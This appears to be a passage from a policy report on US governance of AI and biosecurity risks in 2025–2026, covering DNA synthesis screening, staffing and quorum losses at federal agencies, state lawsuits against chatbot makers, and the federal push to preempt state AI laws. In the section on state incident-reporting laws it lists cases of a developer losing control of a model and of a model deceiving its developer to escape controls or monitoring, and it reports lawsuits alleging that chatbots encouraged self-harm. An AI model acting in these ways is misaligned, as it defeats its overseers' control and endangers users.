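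The rules come in gradually and take full effect in October 2027. NIST has to do most of the preparation, and its duties are "subject to the availability of funding". The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted whether NIST would get the money in time, according to 王方 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal *Science*. NIST already has a programme on the subject, described in its *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. But the policy cannot work until screeners have been verified, so a lack of capacity at NIST could delay everything else.

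### Why a grant condition does not bind every seller

The government may attach conditions to the money it hands out. A university that accepts a grant accepts its terms, and the agency can stop paying if the university breaks them. Those terms don't bind a company that has taken no federal money. To make such a company screen its customers, an agency needs a statute that lets it regulate the sale of synthetic DNA, and Congress has not passed one. An executive order cannot replace that statute because the president needs authority from Congress to impose such a requirement on private companies. This is why Biden had to use a Korean War law, the Defense Production Act, to get reports from AI developers.

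The November policy therefore puts pressure on sellers through their customers. A supplier that wants to sell to universities has to get on the list, and once it has paid for a screening system it may well screen all its customers, though nothing requires it to. NTI points out that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. The policy "encourages" screening of all orders but provides no means of enforcing it.

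This matters more for AI than for older biosecurity worries because much of the concern about chatbots is that they could help an amateur, working alone, do what once took a trained team. Such a person is unlikely to have a federal research grant. 王方 reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomed the policy, hopes it will lead companies to screen all their customers, which would make things harder for skilled people acting alone. The largest suppliers might do so if they decide that running two systems is more trouble than running one, but that would be a commercial decision they could reverse.

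A future president could also rewrite the policy, as Trump did with Biden's. A statute would last longer but could be slower to update as the technology changes.

### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed giving the work to at least four different bodies.

| Bill | Who would be in charge | What it would do | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 3741 | Commerce Department | Make every seller screen orders and customers | In a Senate committee since January 2026 |
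| H.R. 3029 | NIST | Develop voluntary screening standards | Passed the House in July 2026, now in a Senate committee |
| S. 2938 | Energy Department | Evaluate the most powerful AI models before release | No committee vote by August 2026 |
| S. 501 | HHS | Write a strategy on AI threats to public health | No committee vote by August 2026 |

S. 3741 is the bill that would close the gap for private buyers. Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it on January 29, 2026. The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would cover anyone who sells people in the United States synthetic DNA or the machines that make it, including foreign sellers. The Commerce Department would have a year to write the rules and would review them at least every two years. The department would also keep the list of sequences of concern, audit sellers and test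 them at random with fake orders.

The Commerce Department could not impose fines itself. The attorney general would have to sue, and a court could order an individual to pay up to $500,000 or a company up to $750,000. The FCC has the same problem with its robocall fines, but Commerce would be in a stronger position because it could withdraw a seller's approved status, which would prevent anyone with federal funding from buying from that company.

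The bill also gives the science office 90 days to list every federal power over biosecurity, say which agency holds it and judge whether that agency uses it well. The White House ordered a similar inventory of AI powers in 2020, but few agencies completed it. The biosecurity inventory has a better chance of success because one office would do the work and report to Congress.

Choosing Commerce departs from a 2023 Senate bill, S. 2356, which would have had HHS strengthen its own guidance. HHS knows more about pathogens, but it mostly deals with researchers and hospitals. Commerce already regulates exporters and includes NIST, so it is probably the better choice for regulating sellers, provided HHS helps write the list.

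A second bill on the security of DNA synthesis, H.R. 10197, reached the House on August 31, 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*. NTI wants the sponsors to merge it with S. 3741 and pass the result early in the next Congress. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

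H.R. 3029, the only screening bill to pass either chamber, would not require anyone to screen orders. The House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation* lists the lack of new federal mandates among the bill's merits. The bill would give NIST $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. Under the text taken up by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), NIST would bring together companies, universities and non-profits to agree on best practices, and would report to Congress within 18 months of their first meeting. This would help with the November policy, which depends on NIST's standards, but would not change the rules for private orders.

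Mandatory screening has unusually broad support for a new regulation. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting it, along with Nobel laureates, former security officials and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA. FAI, a think tank, helped to organise the letter, and its *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents the range of signatories as the letter's main strength.

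Some of the signatories have commercial reasons to support S. 3741. DNA companies that already screen orders would like their competitors to pay for screening too. AI developers would pay almost nothing under a duty on DNA sellers, but a good deal under a duty to test models. These companies may still be right about DNA, but the AI developers' support for S. 3741 is poor evidence of how they would respond to a bill about their own products.

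*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, a policy brief from Johns Hopkins University (Hopkins, 2026), also finds support in both parties, but warns of gridlock in Congress and of the risk that the industry will capture its regulator. The risk of capture matters because the companies asking for the rules would also help to write them. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar duties within the state, according to The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. A state law could cover some private buyers sooner than Congress will, but not buyers outside California.

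### Britain and the European Union

Britain published screening guidance in October 2024. The guidance is voluntary and covers both sellers and buyers. By early 2026 the government had said it would consider making screening compulsory.

The European Commission went further in December 2025, when it included screening in a proposed regulation on biotechnology. Unlike the American policy, the regulation would directly bind sellers in every member state, whether or not their customers receive public money. National authorities would enforce it. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have to agree on the text first.

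The American market may have some influence abroad even without a treaty. Hopkins argues that foreign companies might adopt screening to keep selling to customers in the United States. That seems plausible for large exporters, but it would give little incentive to companies that sell only in their own countries, so the European proposal would still matter if Congress passed S. 3741.

### Possession, export and investigation

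The law is much stricter about possessing the most dangerous agents than about ordering DNA. The Federal Select Agent Program regulates who may possess, use or transfer the pathogens and toxins on its list. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (part of HHS) and the Agriculture Department run the programme together and revise the list every two years. It applies to private laboratories as well as those with federal grants. Laboratories must have security and safety plans, which the programme reviews.

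The weakness, according to Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, is that an agent outside the list is subject to almost no other federal oversight. They want the programme to regulate agents by what they do rather than by name, as researchers at the think tank RAND proposed in 2025. This would cover new threats sooner, but laboratories would find it harder to know whether the law applied to their work, and a criminal law needs to be clear about that. Federal biosafety requirements have the same limit as the DNA policy, because they mostly do not cover commercial laboratories that run experiments for remote clients unless those laboratories take federal money.

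The Commerce Department controls exports of some DNA synthesis machines and their software. Its rules do not cover most benchtop machines and do not apply to domestic sales. Commerce could add more machines to its control list without Congress, so the problem is more that it has not used its powers than that it lacks them. There is a reasonable case for caution, because a licence requirement would burden ordinary scientific trade and foreign manufacturers might take the business. That case will weaken as the machines improve.

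Gaps in the law are less of a problem for the FBI. Possessing a listed biological agent without authorisation is a crime, and a separate statute bans developing any biological agent for use as a weapon, so the FBI can act before an attack. But it first has to learn about the suspect. The November policy should help, because verified screeners will report flagged orders to the authorities, including the FBI. Private buyers may still order through companies that screen nobody and so have nothing to report.

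If an outbreak occurred, investigators would first have to establish whether it was natural, accidental or deliberate. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues found that the United States needs better tools for this and better ways to share data among health, agriculture, intelligence and law enforcement agencies. They recommend making an intelligence research programme for detecting signs of genetic engineering into a permanent service. Until then, the FBI would have to open a criminal investigation without knowing whether a crime had occurred.

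## 2025 to 2026: staff, budgets and quorums at the responsible agencies

NIST may not get the money to carry out the new DNA policy on time. Several other bodies with power over AI harms have a bigger problem because, since January 2025, they have lost many of their staff, or so many of their members that they cannot vote.

### Staff fell faster than budgets

The FTC's figures in this table are for funded posts, while the others are for people at work. Fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026.

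| Body | Earlier staff | Latest staff | Budget, fiscal 2025 | Budget, fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA | 3,395 (September 2024) | 2,285 (March 2026) | $2.87 billion | $2.61 billion |
| FTC | 1,183 (fiscal 2025) | 1,100 (plan for fiscal 2026) | $425.7 million | $383.7 million |
| FEC | About 300 (October 2024) | 250 (January 2026) | $80.9 million | $80.9 million |

The Congressional Research Service's *DHS Budget Request Analysis* (2026) shows that CISA lost a third of its staff while its budget fell by 9%. A shortage of money therefore explains little of the staff reduction.

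CISA could lose positions and still add staff, because many of its positions are empty. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 would eliminate 867 positions, Cybersecurity Dive reported. In June 2026 Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told Congress that he would rebuild the workforce over about 12 months once the Senate had confirmed a new director, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The budget request would leave CISA with 2,865 positions, 580 more than the number of people it employed in March, though some of those positions may belong to work that the request would move to CISA from another office.

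Rebuilding CISA's staff will be slow. CyberScoop reported that Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told a House hearing he had received no formal request from Mullin for more staff. In September, about 250 prospective hires were still waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

At the FTC, Andrew Ferguson said in 2025 that he was trying to reduce staff to a level "we can actually afford", and that the agency could still function with 1,100 people, according to the payments news site PYMNTS. The FTC's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* included a plan to cut consumer protection, which deals with fraud, from 583 posts to 551. A year later Ferguson sought to restore posts, and the FTC's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026) requests $426.7 million and 1,183 posts. But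 he told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) that he needed the money for expensive lawsuits and for antitrust economists, lawyers and paralegals, so fraud victims may not benefit much from it.

The CFPB had about 1,700 staff at the start of 2025. That April its new leaders tried to dismiss nearly 1,500 of them, but a federal judge blocked the dismissals. In July Congress nearly halved the maximum the bureau may draw from the Federal Reserve, its main source of money. The FCC lost its quorum for about two weeks in June 2025, until a third commissioner arrived.

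### The FEC without a quorum

The FEC had no quorum at any time during the 2026 midterm campaign. By May 1, 2025, President Trump had fired Ellen Weintraub, the Democrat who supported the FCC's plan for AI labels, and two Republicans had resigned, leaving three members. A third Republican resigned that October, leaving only Shana Broussard and Dara Lindenbaum, both Democrats.

In her *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026), Broussard, who chairs the FEC, wrote that staff were still reviewing campaign finance reports, answering questions and accepting complaints. The agency's lawyers were still recommending which complaints to pursue. But without four votes the commission could not settle enforcement cases or audits, write rules, issue advisory opinions or take part in most lawsuits.

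If the cloned Senate candidate in the earlier example had asked voters for money in 2026, the FEC could have accepted a complaint and its lawyers could have recommended an investigation, but the agency could not have opened one. In July two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, asked the FEC for help on AI, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce the law* (2026), but the agency could not have written a rule in response.

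The two commissioners could not approve a budget request, because under the FEC's procedures approval requires members from more than one party. Staff had to submit a draft instead. That draft, the *Fiscal Year 2027 Draft Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), says that the agency had fewer staff in January 2026 than at any time since fiscal 1990. It doesn't give the total for October 2024, but the 17% fall it reports over the next 15 months implies that the total was about 300. The draft asked for $87.8 million, while the White House budget office had proposed $73.9 million.

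Campaign finance law stays in force while the FEC lacks a quorum, and the commission can enforce it once it has a quorum again (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Election Commission*), but that will be too late for some cases. By December 2026, the FEC had a backlog of more than 300 enforcement matters, and about a third were close to the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties (Greenwood, 2026, *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote*).

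The Senate planned to vote on December 7, 2026, on two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, and Greenwood thought they would probably be confirmed. If confirmed, they would bring the commission to four members, so most important decisions would have to be unanimous, and any commissioner could block an investigation.

### Thirty people to test the most powerful models

CAISI is tiny compared with the agencies in the table. It has about 30 staff and less than $15 million a year, according to Gold in the August 2026 CNN report *‘It feels like early COVID’*. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has three times the staff and a much larger budget, although American companies build most of the leading models. The European Commission's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but it is less comparable because it also has to apply the EU's AI Act.

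The Biden administration requested a larger sum, $82.7 million, for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, for fiscal 2025, according to *US Federal Agencies*, a guide by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety advocacy group. The institute may not have received that sum, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure a cut.

CAISI also had no permanent director in August, and Representative Ro Khanna had written to ask the commerce secretary about the vacancy. One AI policy expert told Gold that the job needs someone technical, politically skilled and well known enough to attract experts. A body of 30 people depends heavily on recruiting good staff, so the vacancy probably does more damage than it would at a large department.

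On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give it early access to their models. It deleted the announcement a few days later at the White House's request, because officials thought the announcement would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. Gold reports that the White House also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and to stay out of meetings with other agencies. More staff would not have lifted these restrictions. Some officials wanted a different body to do the testing.

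### What a headcount leaves out

Agencies of the same size can differ greatly in what they can do, partly because their staff differ in skill. CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025 and the agency had not replaced her by the following May, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). The FEC estimated that the people who left in fiscal 2026 had more than 321 years of federal service combined. The agency can fill their posts fairly quickly, but new recruits will take years to learn as much.

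Access to companies' systems also matters. When Anthropic developed Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, some agencies got early access and CISA did not. CISA is supposed to warn power and water companies about such flaws, but its remaining experts could not test the model. CAISI has better access only because developers agree to provide it.

Suing a large company also takes money for the trial. The FTC has been fighting Amazon in court, and a case of that size has to be paid for from the same budget as fraud cases. The agency could therefore hire more fraud investigators and still hesitate to sue a wealthy AI developer.

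Political direction may now matter most. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by a dismissed FTC commissioner that the president can fire the heads of independent agencies without cause (Newhouse 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). Lawyers at the firm Wiley wrote in Law360's *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* that greater presidential control makes FTC enforcement more responsive to changes of administration. A commissioner who wants to bring a case the president opposes can now lose her job for it, and staffing figures do not measure how often that stops a case.

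### The case for a smaller CISA

Efficiency is one of the two main arguments administration officials have made in defense of the cuts at CISA. In January 2026 Madhu Gottumukkala, then the acting director, told a House committee that CISA was "prioritizing what works, eliminating duplication" (Government Executive, 2026). He said it needed "not a larger" workforce "but a more capable and skilled one" (HSToday, *Acting CISA Chief Defends Workforce Cuts, Declares Agency ‘Back on Mission’*, 2026).

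The other defence is that CISA had gone beyond its job. *Trump administration planning major workforce cuts at CISA* (Temple-Raston and Smalley, 2025) reports that the White House believed the agency had helped to suppress conservative views. Some conservatives similarly accuse the FEC's liberal members of stretching election law to limit political speech. In NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question*, Sean Cooksey, the former FEC chair who objected to the FCC's labels, rejected the "biased premise" that more regulation of such speech is good.

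The argument that cuts remove duplication is plausible in principle, since 13 federal agencies were working on scams without a common strategy. But to show that a particular cut does this, officials have to name who else does the work. Gottumukkala did not even tell the committee how many vacancies CISA had when a member asked.

The 2027 request would end CISA's work on election disinformation and on the safety of chemical plants, reduce its force of security advisers around the country and cut training for infrastructure operators. The complaint about conservative views could justify the first of these cuts but does not explain the others. MeriTalk reported that the request would also eliminate 120 of the 145 positions in the programme that manages CISA's relations with outside organisations. CISA said it wanted to concentrate on its formal roles in overseeing risks to particular sectors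 and coordinating other agencies. Those roles depend on the same relationships, because companies have to know whom to call.

Critics say the cuts at CISA have already done visible damage. One industry source told Axios that companies found it harder to know whom to share threat intelligence with. Industry leaders and state and local officials told a senator of "reduced responsiveness and support" (Greig, 2026, *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts*). Criticism has come from both parties. Mark Amodei, the Nevada Republican who chairs the House panel on Homeland Security's budget, said of an effective CISA, "I don't think anybody thinks we have it now."

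Meanwhile, a June 2026 executive order made CISA one of three agencies responsible for setting up classified tests of AI models. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) objects that the order does not specify how CISA will find the staff.

The critics are more convincing overall, partly because Mullin's plan to rebuild the workforce suggests that the administration now thinks CISA is too small. But most of their evidence comes from people who dealt with CISA before the cuts and miss its help, and Axios notes that some experts doubted even then how well the agency protected infrastructure. Nobody has yet independently measured the effect of the cuts. House Democrats asked GAO to do so in August 2026, and GAO was still deciding whether to accept.

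### Unable or unwilling?

When an agency brings no cases, the rest of its behaviour can help to show why.

The FEC's lawyers kept sending recommendations to commissioners who could not legally act on them, and the backlog grew. That backlog of finished work suggests the agency was unable to act rather than unwilling. The FEC also asked for more money than the White House wanted to give it, which an agency content to do nothing would have less reason to do.

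But the FEC had a quorum in September 2024, when it declined to write a federal rule on campaign deepfakes, so the lack of a quorum doesn't explain why there is no such rule. Campaigns & Elections' *What Can Political Pros Expect From the FEC This Year?* described gridlock at the commission as a long-standing frustration for political professionals. Restoring the quorum will probably not produce a rule.

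The Rytr case is better evidence of unwillingness. The FTC's order against the company was already final, and leaving it in place would have taken almost no work. The agency used staff time to cancel it, in a year when it was trying to shrink. It also had enough staff to investigate AI developers in 2026. A staff shortage cannot be the main reason it cancelled the order.

It is harder to tell whether the FTC's rule on impersonating individuals is unfinished because the agency lacks staff or because its leaders don't want it. Writing a rule takes lawyers months, and the agency planned to have fewer people to do the work. If Ferguson gets the larger budget he has requested and the rule still does not advance, a lack of staff will be a much less convincing explanation.

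An agency can also be unable to act because the president or the Senate is unwilling to fill its seats. Trump did not nominate anyone to restore the FEC's quorum until February 2026, nine months after it lapsed, and the Senate took another ten months to schedule a vote. Broussard could do little except ask them to hurry. A president who dislikes the laws a commission enforces can hinder enforcement by firing some of its members and leaving their seats empty, without Congress repealing anything.

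## 2025 to 2026: state attorneys general and the federal attempt to limit state AI law

President Trump can fire FTC commissioners but not state attorneys general. Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and state legislatures set the office's budget. While federal agencies were losing staff and members, state attorneys general started suing AI companies, and the administration started trying to limit what states could do about AI.

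### Statutes that never mention AI

Every state bans deceptive business practices, and most ban unfair ones too. These consumer protection laws resemble Section 5 of the FTC Act, but they often let a state seek civil penalties for a first violation, which Section 5 alone does not. An attorney general can usually demand documents and testimony before filing a lawsuit and, unlike the FCC, does not need the Justice Department to bring the case to court.

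National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) adds privacy, civil rights, data security and child safety laws to the statutes that states can use against AI companies. Several states had used such laws against AI companies before chatbots became the main concern. In 2024 Texas settled under its consumer protection law with Pieces Technologies, which it accused of exaggerating the accuracy of AI software sold to hospitals. The same year it obtained $1.4 billion from Meta over facial recognition under a law on biometric data. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with the student lender Earnest for $2.5 million, partly over allegations that its lending model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Trump had told federal agencies to deprioritise this kind of disparate impact case.

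Attorneys general also investigate together. They can share evidence and legal costs, then negotiate one settlement that each state signs. A company that settles with one state may still have to deal with the others.

### From a warning letter to lawsuits

Families sued over chatbots before any state did. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose service Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. Her 14-year-old son had spent months talking to one of its chatbots before he died by suicide.

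After the press published internal Meta documents showing that the company had allowed its chatbots to engage in romantic role-play with children, 44 attorneys general sent a joint letter on August 25, 2025, to 13 companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies (Tennessee Attorney General, *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI*, 2025). They admitted in the letter that governments had been too slow to deal with social media, according to the Louisiana Attorney General, and warned the companies that "if you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it."

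A letter cannot compel anything, but states also opened investigations and filed lawsuits. PPC Land reported that Texas had opened investigations of Meta and Character.AI a week before the letter. In January 2026 Kentucky became the first state to sue Character Technologies. That month the company and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. Character.AI had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. It is hard to say how much the states contributed to that change, because the families' lawsuits were also putting pressure on the company.

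On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. On October 14, eight more states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. All eight accused the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety tests and failing to protect minors, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Some added claims under other laws.

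| State | Laws it relies on | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance | Also sues OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Iowa | Consumer protection | Seeks higher penalties for harm to older people |
| Arizona | Consumer protection | Objects to unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice |
| Arkansas | Consumer protection, children's privacy, negligence, public nuisance, defective design | Alleges that OpenAI collected data on minors that state law bans it from collecting |
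| Montana | Consumer protection, privacy | Alleges that OpenAI took minors' data and precise locations without consent |
| Nebraska | Consumer protection, online design code | Uses a law on how online services must treat children |

Iowa's petition against OpenAI shows how much an attorney general can do with an old statute. It accuses the company of failing to warn users properly about ChatGPT or restrict its use by minors, despite reports that the chatbot had given false medical advice and encouraged self-harm. It cites lawsuits by parents, including a couple who say their teenage son died from a combination of drugs that ChatGPT had told him was safe. Parents who sue over a death have to prove that the chatbot caused it, but Iowa can win an injunction under its Consumer Fraud Act without proving that anyone relied on a false claim or suffered damage.

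The states filed separately so that each could use its own statute and courts. Nebraska's attorney general, Mike Hilgers, wanted "Nebraska parents" on the jury (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

Chatbot makers have two obvious defences, and neither looks decisive. The first is Section 230, which applies to what users post. But a chatbot writes its own answers, and a claim about the company's advertising does not depend on what anyone posted. The second is that a chatbot's output is protected speech. The judge in Garcia's case was not prepared to accept this when she let most of the claims proceed in May 2025, but that was one trial court's ruling, and the case settled before an appeals court could consider the question.

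### Two million children's accounts for sale

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and proposed to sell its assets, including users' conversations. Bankruptcy normally freezes lawsuits against a company. Governments can still enforce laws that protect the public, but they cannot collect money outside the bankruptcy. States can also object to a sale.

Two days after the filing, 39 states and the District of Columbia gave the court notice that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy. The notice quoted a chatbot that had posed as a therapist and promised a tester, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me," according to Jones (2026), in *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data*. In November, 41 states and the District challenged the terms of the auction. The terms did not require the buyer to protect the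 chats the company held from more than 21 million American accounts, at least 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users' Private Chats* (2026). The only bidder the company had named was formed the day before it was selected, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*.

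The attorneys general argued that the company had promised never to sell users' data. Such a promise matters because a bankrupt company can sell personal data against its own privacy policy only with the court's approval after an independent review. Jones wanted the judge to pause the sale altogether until he knew whether the company had the right to collect the data and train its models on it.

Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. The company said the transfer would exclude accounts and data belonging to under-18s. This answered one of the states' strongest objections, but adults' chats would still go to the buyer, and users enter their own ages, which may be false.

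### The FTC asks questions

In January 2025, just before the change of administration, the FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department, over Andrew Ferguson's objection. That September, 17 days after the states' letter, it ordered seven companies to explain how they tested companion chatbots and limited harm to minors. For these orders, it used its power to study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

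On the day the eight states sued OpenAI, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for information about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The demands are part of an investigation that could lead to a lawsuit. A year after its first orders, the FTC was still asking OpenAI for documents, while nine states had sued the company. A gap in the law does not explain this difference, because Section 5 covers false claims about a chatbot's safety about as well as the state statutes do.

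### Laws that require developers to report incidents

Consumer protection law mostly works after someone has been hurt and complained. California and New York have also passed laws that require the developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents themselves.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | RAISE Act |
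| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who can sue | Attorney general | Attorney general |

If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, a developer in California has only 24 hours, and must tell whichever police or public safety body is appropriate. Four kinds of event count as a "critical safety incident" in California, and New York's amended law largely follows the same list:

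- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), alters them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
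- A model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can give a warning before anyone is harmed. The others mostly concern disasters, so an AI agent that broke into another company's computers and hurt nobody could easily fall outside them. A chatbot that encouraged one teenager to kill himself would too. California has a separate law for companion chatbots, SB 243, which requires operators to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and, from July 2027, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

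California's emergency office coordinates the response to fires and earthquakes and has little experience of AI. It can pass reports to other state and federal bodies, roughly as the state's expert report on frontier AI recommended. New York's choice of a financial regulator also seems odd, but that department has long supervised banks' cybersecurity and already receives reports of breaches within 72 hours.

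### The December 2025 order

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which treats a patchwork of state AI laws as an obstacle to American leadership in AI. According to the law firm Proskauer, the order sets out a process for discouraging, challenging and potentially preempting those laws. Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The order gave the work to several bodies:

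- The Justice Department had to create an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states.
- The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state laws by March 11, 2026, and set conditions that would deny some federal broadband money to states that had them.
- The FCC had to consider a national standard for AI reporting and disclosure that would override state rules.
- The FTC had to explain when a state law that makes AI models alter truthful answers conflicts with the federal ban on deception.
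- White House advisers had to draft a preemption bill for Congress, which was to leave child safety laws alone.

The order could not cancel any state statute. The Constitution makes itself, treaties and laws passed by Congress supreme over state law, but not a president's instructions to his own departments. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), when it held that a memorandum from President George W. Bush could not make Texas set aside its rules of criminal procedure, even to carry out a treaty obligation.

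The privacy group EPIC goes further and argues that no agency can override a state AI law either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This is too broad as a general rule, because an agency's regulation can override state law if Congress has given the agency power over the subject. But Congress has never given the FCC general authority over AI, and an FTC policy statement does not bind the courts.

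The FTC published its proposed statement on July 1, 2026. It addresses whether a company deceives consumers by manipulating an AI system contrary to their reasonable expectations of objectivity and accuracy. If so, the administration can argue that a state may not require the manipulation. According to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026), the proposal singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed.

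### Colorado and Minnesota in court

The order named only one state AI law, Colorado's, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The Colorado law required companies to take steps against discrimination by software used in decisions such as hiring, mortgage lending and college admissions. Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the law took effect, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later.

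The Justice Department argued that Colorado's law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. The law exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or "redress historic discrimination", and the department said this amounted to permitting discrimination. It did not argue that the president's order overrode the law. Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the judge had ruled on its request for an injunction, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

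The state legislature then replaced the law with a weaker one that takes effect in January 2027. AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026) says the new law drops the mandatory bias audits and disclosures. The administration got much of what it wanted but did not win a ruling to use against other states. The lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the change, because Colorado's governor had doubted the law when he signed it in 2024 and the legislature had already postponed it once.

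Minnesota kept defending its ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs. xAI sued over the ban in July, and the Justice Department supported the company (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law while the case continued, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. Because the ruling rested largely on the delay, and xAI's claim rests on free speech, neither case has yet tested the idea that federal policy on AI overrides state law.

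The order does not seem to have deterred many legislatures. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found six months later that states were increasingly regulating AI.

### Congress has not settled it

Congress has the power to override, or preempt, state AI laws but has repeatedly declined to use it. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters of preemption tried and failed to add it to the annual defence bill. Meanwhile, 36 attorneys general from both parties urged Congress to leave state laws alone.

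The most serious attempt since then was a draft bill from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, on June 4, 2026. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In return, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks and undergo audits twice a year. Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

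As worded, the draft would probably suspend the California and New York reporting laws, which apply to developers of powerful models. A lawsuit over misleading advertising would have a good chance of surviving, since consumer protection law does not target AI development. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible.

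### Fifty enforcers

When Kansas attorney general Kris Kobach announced his lawsuit, he said waiting for a national solution would be "foolish" because members of Congress had introduced more than 150 AI bills and most had not even had a committee vote. Kobach is a Republican, as are seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October, so his argument is hard to dismiss as opposition to Trump.

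The usual objection to state AI laws is that companies will face fifty sets of duties. National Law Review warns that a start-up may comply with the law in its home state and unknowingly break another's. This is a real burden, but a company can meet many of the duties at once. A developer that reports an incident within 72 hours, for example, will normally also meet California's 15-day deadline. Other demands are harder to meet together. West Virginia complains that ChatGPT does not verify users' ages, while Montana accuses OpenAI of taking too much data from minors. A company may have to collect more personal data to satisfy West Virginia and then handle it carefully enough to satisfy Montana.

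A more serious problem is that one state's court could set policy for the whole country. The October lawsuits seek injunctions that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. OpenAI cannot stop testing a model only in Iowa, so a state judge would be deciding a national question using evidence about one state's consumers. Penalties and advertising rules raise this problem far less.

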